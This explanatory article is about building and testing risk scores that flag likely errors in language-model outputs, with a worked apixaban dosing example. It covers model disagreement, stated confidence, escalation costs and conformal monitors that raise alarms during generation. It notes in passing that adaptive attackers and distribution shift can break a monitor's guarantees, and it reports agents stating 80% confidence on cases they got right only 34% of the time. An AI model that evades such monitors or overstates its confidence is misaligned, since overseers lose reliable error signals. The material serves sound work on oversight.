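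Replacing a reader with AI also halved the number of human readings before arbitration, but arbitrations rose by 53%. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* estimated from past cases that arbitrations would rise by 60%. At the London centre that arbitrated only disagreements, arbitrations more than doubled. The review *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography* found that recalls rose in some programmes and fell in others, and attributed the difference to the thresholds and how each programme settled disagreements rather than to the algorithm.

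Thresholds chosen on old data may also perform differently in use. Dembrower and colleagues used past mammograms to set theirs so that one radiologist and the AI would find 2% more cancers than two radiologists. In the trial, they found 4% more, but the result could also have been worse than expected.

### Language models in use

*Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* describes real data on disagreement between AI and people as scarce, even in breast screening. There is far less for language models. No published study seems to have computed disagreement or confidence in a working language-model system, checked both the outputs the system flagged and a sample of those it accepted, and reported how well the signal predicted errors.

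The closest evidence comes from a study at the Mayo Clinic. *Development and Clinical Validation of an Automated LLM Judge* used 1,285 exchanges in which an AI assistant answered 112 patients' questions about their procedures. Physicians labelled each exchange, and a second language model judged the exchanges without seeing the labels. The judge accepted 94.6% of the responses that physicians considered correct and rejected 90.2% of those they considered incorrect. Together with the other published figures, these rates imply that physicians considered about 28% of the responses incorrect and that about 86% of the judge's rejections matched the physicians' labels.

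If only 5% of responses were incorrect and the judge performed equally well, about 47% of its rejections would be right. The judge worked on saved exchanges, so the study doesn't show whether a warning would have reached anyone in time. Each patient also contributed an average of 11 exchanges, which makes the exchanges less varied than if each had come from a different patient.

Field data can also reveal errors in the reference data. *Leveraging large language models to populate structured clinical case report forms* compared information that a language model extracted from cancer patients' notes with the hospital's routine records. The model gave a conflicting value in 8.6% of cases in the test data, and a manual review found that about 7.5% of the routine test data was wrong. In such a system, a disagreement should prompt someone to check the record as well as the model. In the apixaban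 case, the outdated weight was in the patient's record, so a comparison that treated the record as correct would have blamed the component that gave the right dose.

Some designers already use disagreement to organise human review without knowing how well it predicts error. *LLM-Assisted Review Prioritization for German Statutory Health Insurance Websites* (2026) ran two model configurations on real insurers' websites and queued the cases they classified differently for review. The size of the queue shows how much work reviewers would face, but the error rate can't be calculated without human labels. Under the paper's design, agreement doesn't close a case, because both configurations may lack the same source or make the same mistake.

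Other studies address deployment but measure performance on test cases. *READY or Not* (2026) evaluated agents meant for business use, which had to return a verdict on each case. When they answered "yes", they succeeded 86% of the time and stated an average confidence of 89%. When they answered that a case was medically ambiguous, they succeeded 34% of the time, but their average confidence was still 80%. The paper also calculated what share of cases people would have to review to meet three reliability targets. For Claude Opus 5, the share was 0.8% at the lowest target, 22.4% at the middle one and 37.9% at the highest. For Gemini 3.1 Pro, it was 100% at the two higher targets, so its confidence scores would not have reduced the reviewers' work there.

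*Pinocchio* (2026) estimates savings for a financial adviser that sends uncertain answers to human analysts. Reviewing all 1,930 queries at $50 each would cost $96,500. Sending some to junior analysts at $20 and answering others automatically at $0.50 would reduce the cost to $60,244, but 27 of the automatic answers would be wrong. The queries came from a benchmark, and the prices were assumed. The researchers didn't measure how many errors the analysts would catch, or what the 27 wrong answers would cost the people who received them.

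## How to build and test a combined risk score

Disagreement, self-reported confidence and knowledge updates can each catch errors that the others miss, so a designer might combine them into one risk score. Suppose the designer does this for the assistant that answered the apixaban question. Each answer should have a score before the doctor acts on it, and that score should match the probability that the answer is wrong.

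### Defining the error and labelling a sample

The designer must first decide what counts as an error and which unit it applies to. Here the unit is one answer to one dosage question, and an error is a dose that differs from the one a pharmacist would choose with the full, current record. The unit matters because a score calibrated for one unit isn't automatically calibrated for another. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026) points out, for example, that a well-calibrated score for single tokens isn't automatically a calibrated probability for a whole document.

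The assistant then logs its signals before anyone knows whether the answer is right. The log should hold each component's separate answer, the stated confidence (or a note that it is missing), how surprising any new evidence was, the answer's length, the step number and the model version. Later events, such as a doctor changing the order, can't be inputs because they won't have happened when the next answer is scored.

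Next, pharmacists check a random sample of answers. Errors are rare, so the designer may want to sample disputed answers more heavily, which works if every answer has a known chance of selection. In this invented example, the assistant has given 10,000 answers.

| | Answers | Checked | Wrong among those checked | Estimated errors overall |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Some disagreement | 1,000 | 200 | 60 | 300 |
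| No disagreement | 9,000 | 300 | 6 | 180 |

Each checked answer in the first row stands for 5 answers, and each in the second row for 30. The estimated error rate is therefore 480 in 10,000, or 4.8%. Without these weights, the estimate would be 66 in 500, or 13.2%.

If the pharmacists had checked only disputed answers, they would have missed all 180 errors in the second row. These cases of false agreement make up more than a third of all errors. A score fitted to the disputed answers alone would use no data about them.

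Escalation can distort the labels too. If a pharmacist corrects a dose before the patient gets it, the label should still record that the assistant's original answer was wrong. For agents, Lin and colleagues note that using a score to stop runs also limits which later steps evaluators can observe. They recommend not letting the score stop runs during the evaluation, or correcting for the effect.

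### Fitting the score

Logistic regression is a simple way to turn several signals into a probability of error, or risk. It adds up the weighted signals to get the log-odds of an error, which is the natural logarithm of risk/(1 − risk). The coefficients below are invented, but in practice a designer would fit them to the labelled answers, using the sampling weights.

log-odds = −4 + 5 × disagreement + 2 × (1 − confidence) + 0.5 × surprise

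Disagreement is the share of the four separate answers (three samples and the second model's answer) that differ from the final one. Surprise is measured in nats and is zero if no new evidence has arrived. The system converts log-odds z into a risk by computing 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ).

| | Apixaban case | Same case without the nurse's note |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Disagreement | 0.50 | 0 |
| 1 − confidence | 0.08 | 0.08 |
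| Surprise | 3.0 | 0 |
| Log-odds | 0.16 | −3.84 |
| Risk | 54% | 2.1% |

Most of the difference comes from disagreement, which multiplies the odds of an error by e^2.5, or about 12. The surprising weight multiplies them by another 4.5. The stated confidence of 92% barely matters in either case.

The assistant's answer of 5 mg is wrong in both columns, because the woman weighs 58 kg whether or not a nurse has recorded it. The 2.1% can still be a good estimate. If the score is calibrated, about one in 48 answers with those signals is wrong, and this is one of them.

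A correction casts doubt on earlier answers but makes later ones safer. The designer should therefore record whether each answer came before or after the correction and fit a separate coefficient on surprise for each case.

Many designers skip the fitting and choose weights by hand, for example

score = 0.5 × disagreement + 0.3 × (1 − confidence) + 0.2 × surprise/5

The apixaban case scores 0.39, and the version without the note scores 0.02. These scores only rank the answers, so 0.39 does not mean a 39% risk. Doubling all three weights would change the scores to 0.79 and 0.05 but leave the order of the answers unchanged. To turn the scores into probabilities, the designer needs labelled answers that show how often answers scoring near 0.39 are wrong. The designer can then fit a logistic regression with the hand-made score as its only input.

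### What the score has to beat

The simplest baseline assigns every answer the overall error rate as its risk. If 4.8% of answers are wrong, this baseline has a Brier score of 0.048 × 0.952 = 0.046, so a combined score with a Brier score of 0.045 barely improves on it. In the household tests by Lin and colleagues, the same comparison showed that the Llama agent's recalibrated forecasts were uninformative. Their calibration error was below 0.001, but their Brier score was 0.098, the same as a constant forecast would get, and their AUROC was 0.498, about chance.

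Each signal alone is a tougher baseline for the combined score, and agreement among samples is probably the hardest to beat. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) found that sample agreement had about twice the resolution of stated confidence but used about ten times as much compute. Resolution is the part of the Brier score that rewards telling easy cases from hard ones.

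The designer should also try answer length and, for agents, the step number, which ranked long household runs better than the agents' own forecasts did. Neither requires extra model calls. If a combined score only matches them, it may reflect only the tendency of hard questions to produce long answers.

*DiscoUQ* (Jiang, 2026) reports one of the fuller tests of a combined score. Five copies of Qwen3.5-27B, each with a different role, answered 2,750 questions from four benchmarks. When they disagreed, the same model read their reasoning and rated features of the disagreement, such as whether the two sides cited the same evidence and how strong the minority's argument was. A logistic regression combined these ratings with the share of votes for the majority answer.

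| Score | Average AUROC | Average ECE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.724 | 0.128 |
| Vote share | 0.770 | 0.084 |
| A model that reads all five answers | 0.791 | 0.098 |
| Logistic regression | 0.802 | 0.036 |

The combined score improves modestly on the vote share's ranking, but it did worse on one benchmark, ARC-Challenge (0.766 against 0.796). The calibration column overstates the regression's advantage, because the regression was fitted to labelled answers and the vote share wasn't. A fairer baseline would fit a logistic regression to the vote share alone, which might close much of the calibration gap.

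The benefit was clearer for a system that may decline to answer. On MMLU, the combined score let the system answer 65.6% of the questions at 95% accuracy, compared with 40.4% for the vote share. The combined score helped much less with false agreement. When all five agents gave the same answer on StrategyQA, a set of yes/no questions, the score's AUROC was only 0.59.

Adding inputs doesn't always improve a risk score. A small neural network that used 17 features, including stated confidence, had an average AUROC of 0.790 when it trained on a few hundred questions from a single benchmark. It reached 0.824 when it trained on three benchmarks and was tested on the fourth. The logistic regression scored 0.802 either way, which suggests that a simple model is the safer choice when labels are scarce.

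A hybrid of several confidence signals also had the best AUROC and Brier score of the methods tested in *Confidence Estimation in Automatic Short Answer Grading with LLMs* (2026). No published test seems to combine disagreement, stated confidence and the size of knowledge updates, so it is still unknown whether the third signal adds anything to the first two.

### Keeping related cases together

A risk score should be tested on answers that weren't used to fit it. All answers about one patient should go on the same side of the split, and so should repeated runs of the same task. One patient may account for a dozen answers, and a random split can put some in the training set and others in the test set. The model can then learn that patient's peculiarities and look better than it is.

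This kind of overlap also occurs in published benchmarks. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a study of alarms based on language models' internal activity, found that 207 of the 969 distinct requests in one benchmark's official test set also appeared in its training set. The researchers had to remove the repeated requests to confirm that the study's main comparison still held.

Uncertainty estimates need the same grouping. To bootstrap the results from 100 patients, the designer draws 100 patients at random with replacement, keeps all of each patient's answers, refits the score and its baselines, and records the difference in performance. Repeating this a few thousand times gives a range for the difference.

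Resampling without refitting can understate uncertainty. When Lin and colleagues resampled whole runs without refitting, the 95% interval for a recalibrated forecast's calibration error was 0.018 to 0.076. With refitting, the interval widened to 0.017 to 0.133, and one apparent calibration advantage in the study disappeared.

They also measured how much a designer gains from more labels. Their fitted scores were better calibrated than the agent's raw forecast in about three-quarters of the comparisons with only 25 labelled runs, and in almost all of them with 200. But the AUROC of the step-number baseline stayed near 0.56 no matter how many labelled runs they used. If a score ranks answers badly, more labels probably won't help much, and the designer needs a better signal.

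Opposite errors can cancel out in an average, as they did in the agents' forecasts, so the designer should compare predicted and observed error rates separately for each type of question, stage of a run and model version. It also helps to test the score on answers from a later month than the training data, since the hospital will use it on later answers. When the model changes, the old coefficients are only a starting point until pharmacists have labelled some of the new version's answers.

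### Labels that flatter a signal

Pharmacists' time is expensive, so designers often use a program to check which answers are right. The program's mistakes mostly pull AUROC toward 0.5 if they are unrelated to the risk signal, but if they are related to it, they can make a worthless signal look good.

If half of 80 right answers and half of 20 wrong ones are long, length has an AUROC of 0.5 because it is unrelated to correctness. If the grading program then marks 20 of the long right answers as wrong, 30 of the 40 answers labeled wrong are long, but only 20 of the 60 labeled right are. The AUROC of length rises to 0.71, although the answers haven't changed.

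*Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (Santilli, Goliński and colleagues, 2025) found this effect in common benchmarks. It scored eight uncertainty methods against seven ways of grading answers, using four models and four datasets. Some graders measured how many words an answer shared with a reference answer, and one widely used version favoured short answers. Answer length alone was competitive with the real uncertainty methods when grading was based on shared words or similar meaning, but it came last when language models were the judges. Model judges also agreed best with human labels on 450 of the answers.

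Santilli and colleagues therefore recommend model judges, after a check against human labels. They also warn that results may be inflated if the same model is both the judge and part of the risk signal. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers, and a second model disputes 8 of them and falsely agrees with the other 12. If the second model is also the judge, it accepts those 12 as correct, so disagreement seems to catch every error when it catches only 40%. A judge from another company may share some of those mistakes, so a pharmacist should still review a random sample of the answers the judge accepted.

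### Disagreement without an error

Some questions have no single right answer. A patient's age, weight and creatinine determine the correct dose of apixaban, but whether she should take a blood thinner at all may depend on how she weighs the risk of a stroke against the risk of a serious bleed. Two careful doctors could disagree about that without either being wrong. If a checker labeled one doctor's answer an error, the label would only reflect the checker's own view.

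Wawer and Chudziak (2026), in *Knowing When to Escalate*, study this problem in content moderation. Five agents, all copies of GPT-5.4-Nano, judged whether to keep or remove online comments, each with a different priority, such as preventing harm or protecting free expression. The researchers grouped 1,000 comments by whether at least four of the five agents reached the same verdict and whether the agents' written reasons were similar. They then compared how much human annotators had disagreed about the comments in each group, on a scale from 0 to 1.

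| Agents' verdicts | Agents' reasons | Comments | Average human disagreement |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Different | Similar | 127 | 0.81 |
| Different | Different | 635 | 0.73 |
| Same | Similar | 41 | 0.59 |
| Same | Different | 197 | 0.34 |

When agents give similar reasons but different verdicts, they may understand the comment in the same way and differ over values. People disagreed most about these comments. Using the groups to identify the most divisive comments gave an AUROC of 0.72, compared with 0.66 for a measure using only the agents' votes.

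It's less clear that the signal identifies conflicts of values. People may also disagree because a comment is vague or lacks context, and Wawer and Chudziak say their method can't tell these causes apart. The third row also fits the theory poorly. People disagreed more about these comments than about those in the last row, even though the agents agreed on them for similar reasons, which was supposed to make them the best candidates for automatic decisions. There were only 41 comments in the third row, so the difference may be due to chance.

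The designer should give questions on which experts disagree their own label, rather than counting the answers as right or wrong when fitting the probability of error. The system can send these questions to whoever has the authority to decide, which for the blood thinner means the doctor and the patient.

A model's samples can also agree when a question is ambiguous, even though another reading would lead to a different answer. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) found that models given an ambiguous question overwhelmingly picked one reading and answered confidently.

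### Setting the escalation threshold

Once the score gives probabilities, the designer can use costs to decide which answers to escalate. If a check always fixes an error, escalation is worthwhile when

risk × loss from an error > cost of the check

Say a pharmacist's check costs $10 and a wrong dose does $400 of harm on average. The risk threshold for requesting a check is 10/400, or 2.5%. The apixaban answer has a risk of 54% and an expected loss of $216, so the system sends it to the pharmacist. Without the nurse's note, the expected loss is $8.40, and the system accepts the answer.

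At the same prices, checking the 1,000 disputed answers in the labelling example costs $10,000 and prevents about $120,000 of harm. Checking the other 9,000 would cost $90,000 and prevent $72,000 of harm, so the rule leaves them unchecked, with an estimated 180 errors. A hospital might find that unacceptable, which would mean it puts the loss from a wrong dose above $500, the point at which checking answers with a 2% risk becomes worth the money.

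*Act or Escalate?* (2026) proves that this threshold is the only one that minimises expected cost if the probabilities are calibrated. If the probabilities are all too high or too low by the same amount, the expected cost grows with that amount.

Pharmacists also make mistakes. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* shows that if a checked answer still has a probability r of being wrong, review is worthwhile only when the original risk exceeds r + cost/loss. With r at 3%, the threshold in the example rises from 2.5% to 5.5%. The threshold could rise further if the pharmacist reads the same outdated record as the assistant, because r would then be highest when the assistant is wrong.

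The limit on checking is often staff rather than money. If pharmacists can check only 50 answers a day, they should check the 50 with the largest expected saving after subtracting the cost of the check, according to *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026). Those won't always be the 50 with the highest risk.

### Which disagreement is worth resolving

Settling a small disagreement can be more useful than settling a large one. If two models read an 82-year-old's weight as 75 kg and 95 kg, the apixaban dose is the same either way because both figures are above 60 kg. A disagreement between 59 kg and 61 kg is a tenth of the size but could change the dose. Before escalating, a system can recompute the answer with each disputed value and check whether it changes.

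Tan, Sagan and colleagues (2026), in *When Should Humans Step In?*, give a more general rule. An AI assesses several aspects of a case, and a person has time to assess only a few of them. In their simplest model, the value of asking the person about one aspect is

(relevance to the outcome)² × variance of the human judgment that the AI's assessment can't predict

The formula doesn't include the size of the gap between the AI's rating and the person's. An AI that always rates clarity two points too high disagrees with people every time, but a designer can subtract the two points without asking anyone. A person's judgment is more useful where the AI gives nearly every case the same rating but people's ratings vary.

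They tested the rule on 3,408 papers submitted to a machine learning conference, with the average reviewer score as the outcome. Human judgments on the three aspects the rule chose predicted that score about as well as judgments on all ten. When only two aspects were allowed, choosing those with the largest predicted gap between AI and human was worse by 0.08 to 0.14 points on the reviewers' scale, and hardly better than choosing at random.

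A language model that had read the existing reviews simulated the human judgments, so the results are probably optimistic. The rule also chose the same three aspects for every paper, so a sensible fixed list would have done as well. It never chose ethics, because few reviews mentioned it. Tan and colleagues recommend always sending rarely mentioned aspects to a person and giving a random share of cases a full human review. A hospital could do the same with rare but dangerous drugs, because the data may include too few errors involving them to estimate the risk.

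### Conformal risk control

A cost threshold is reliable only if the probabilities it uses are accurate. Conformal risk control chooses a threshold that limits one kind of mistake even if the score is badly calibrated. *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2026) applies it to monitoring a model while it writes. A verifier model scores the text after each step, giving higher scores to text that looks safer or more likely to be right. The monitor raises an alarm the first time a score falls below a threshold λ.

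The designer picks a limit ε on false alarms, such as 10%, and collects n labelled outputs that turned out to be fine. If k of them would have set off an alarm at a given λ, that threshold is allowed when

(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ ε

The designer then uses the highest allowed λ, because it catches the most errors. With 199 good outputs and a limit of 10%, up to 19 of them may trigger an alarm. With fewer than nine good outputs, no threshold qualifies.

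The extra 1 comes from counting the next output along with the labelled ones. Suppose we rank all n + 1 good outputs, each by its lowest score. If nothing distinguishes the next output from the others, it is equally likely to take any rank. It causes a false alarm only if it ranks among the k + 1 lowest, which has a probability of at most (k + 1)/(n + 1).

The argument holds even if the verifier is inaccurate, but it requires exchangeability, meaning that shuffling the labelled and future outputs together would not change their joint distribution. The limit holds on average over the labelled sets the designer might have drawn, so an unlucky set can still give a threshold that is too high. Schirmer and colleagues also test a stricter version that limits how often this happens but misses more errors.

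The researchers tested the monitor on competition mathematics, using solutions from Claude Haiku 4.5, which got 90% of the problems right, and Mistral-7B, which got 26%. False alarms stayed within the chosen limits. *A Simpler Method to Monitor Models*, a summary that calls the system CRC Monitor, reports that it caught about 75% of Claude's wrong solutions and 80% of Mistral's when the false-alarm limit was 20%. On average, the alarms came a little over a third of the way through the reasoning.

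Most alarms could still be false, as with the Autopilot warnings. Out of 1,000 solutions from Claude, about 75 of the 100 wrong ones would set off an alarm, but so would up to 180 of the 900 right ones.

The method can't make up for a weak signal. When the researchers replaced the verifier's score with Mistral's own token probabilities, the monitor caught about half of the wrong solutions at a false-alarm limit near 30%, compared with more than 90% when it used the verifier. A designer can limit missed errors instead of false alarms by applying the same formula to wrong outputs, but with a weak signal the monitor would then interrupt a large share of correct outputs.

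A hospital may care most about the error rate among the answers it accepts, but the simple formula doesn't work for that rate. The formula needs a quantity that moves in only one direction as the threshold changes, and the error rate among accepted answers can go up or down. The hospital can instead limit the share of all answers that are both wrong and accepted, which never rises as the acceptance threshold gets stricter.

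A new model version, a different mix of patients or an attacker who adapts to the monitor can break exchangeability. Successive steps of one agent run aren't exchangeable, because each depends on the one before, so the labelled unit should be the whole run.

*From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* shows how far the false-alarm rate can drift from its target. The researchers set an alarm threshold using 100 safe cases, aiming for a false-alarm rate of at most 10%. They then tested it on 75 safe cases that involved different user tasks, as cases in a real deployment would. If the test cases had been like the original 100, about 4 would have set off the alarm. Instead, 14 did, which would happen by chance less than 0.2% of the time.

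### How many accepted answers to check

Suppose pharmacists check 300 randomly chosen answers that the system accepted and find no errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of this is (1 − p)³⁰⁰, which is about 5% when p is 1%. The pharmacists can therefore be 95% confident that the error rate is below about 1%, but 100,000 accepted answers could still include about 1,000 wrong doses. When no errors are found, the upper limit is roughly 3 divided by the number of answers checked, so lowering it to 0.1% takes about 3,000 answers without an error.

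The limit rises quickly if the check finds errors. With one error in 300 answers, the true rate could be as high as 1.6%, and with two it could be 2.1%. In the labelling example, 6 of the 300 undisputed answers were wrong. The best estimate is 2%, but the true rate could be as high as 3.9%. Since checking is worthwhile above 2.5%, the sample is too small to show whether the hospital should check those answers. If the true rate is 2%, it would take a little over 2,000 checked answers to show that it is below 2.5%.

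A larger labelled sample can also reduce how many answers people have to review. In *JEV-as-a-Judge* (2026), a system of model judges escalated its doubtful verdicts, using a threshold chosen to keep errors below a statistical limit. With 96 labelled cases, the threshold had to be conservative, and the system typically escalated 32% of verdicts. With 384 cases, it escalated 13%, and the error rate fell from 5.2% to 2.9%.

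These calculations treat each answer as independent evidence. If the 300 answers concern only 30 patients, with ten answers each and a correlation of 0.2 between errors for the same patient, they provide about as much evidence as 300/(1 + 9 × 0.2), or 107, independent answers. Finding no errors would then rule out only error rates above about 2.8%. Checking one answer from each of 300 patients requires the same number of checks but lowers that limit to 1%.
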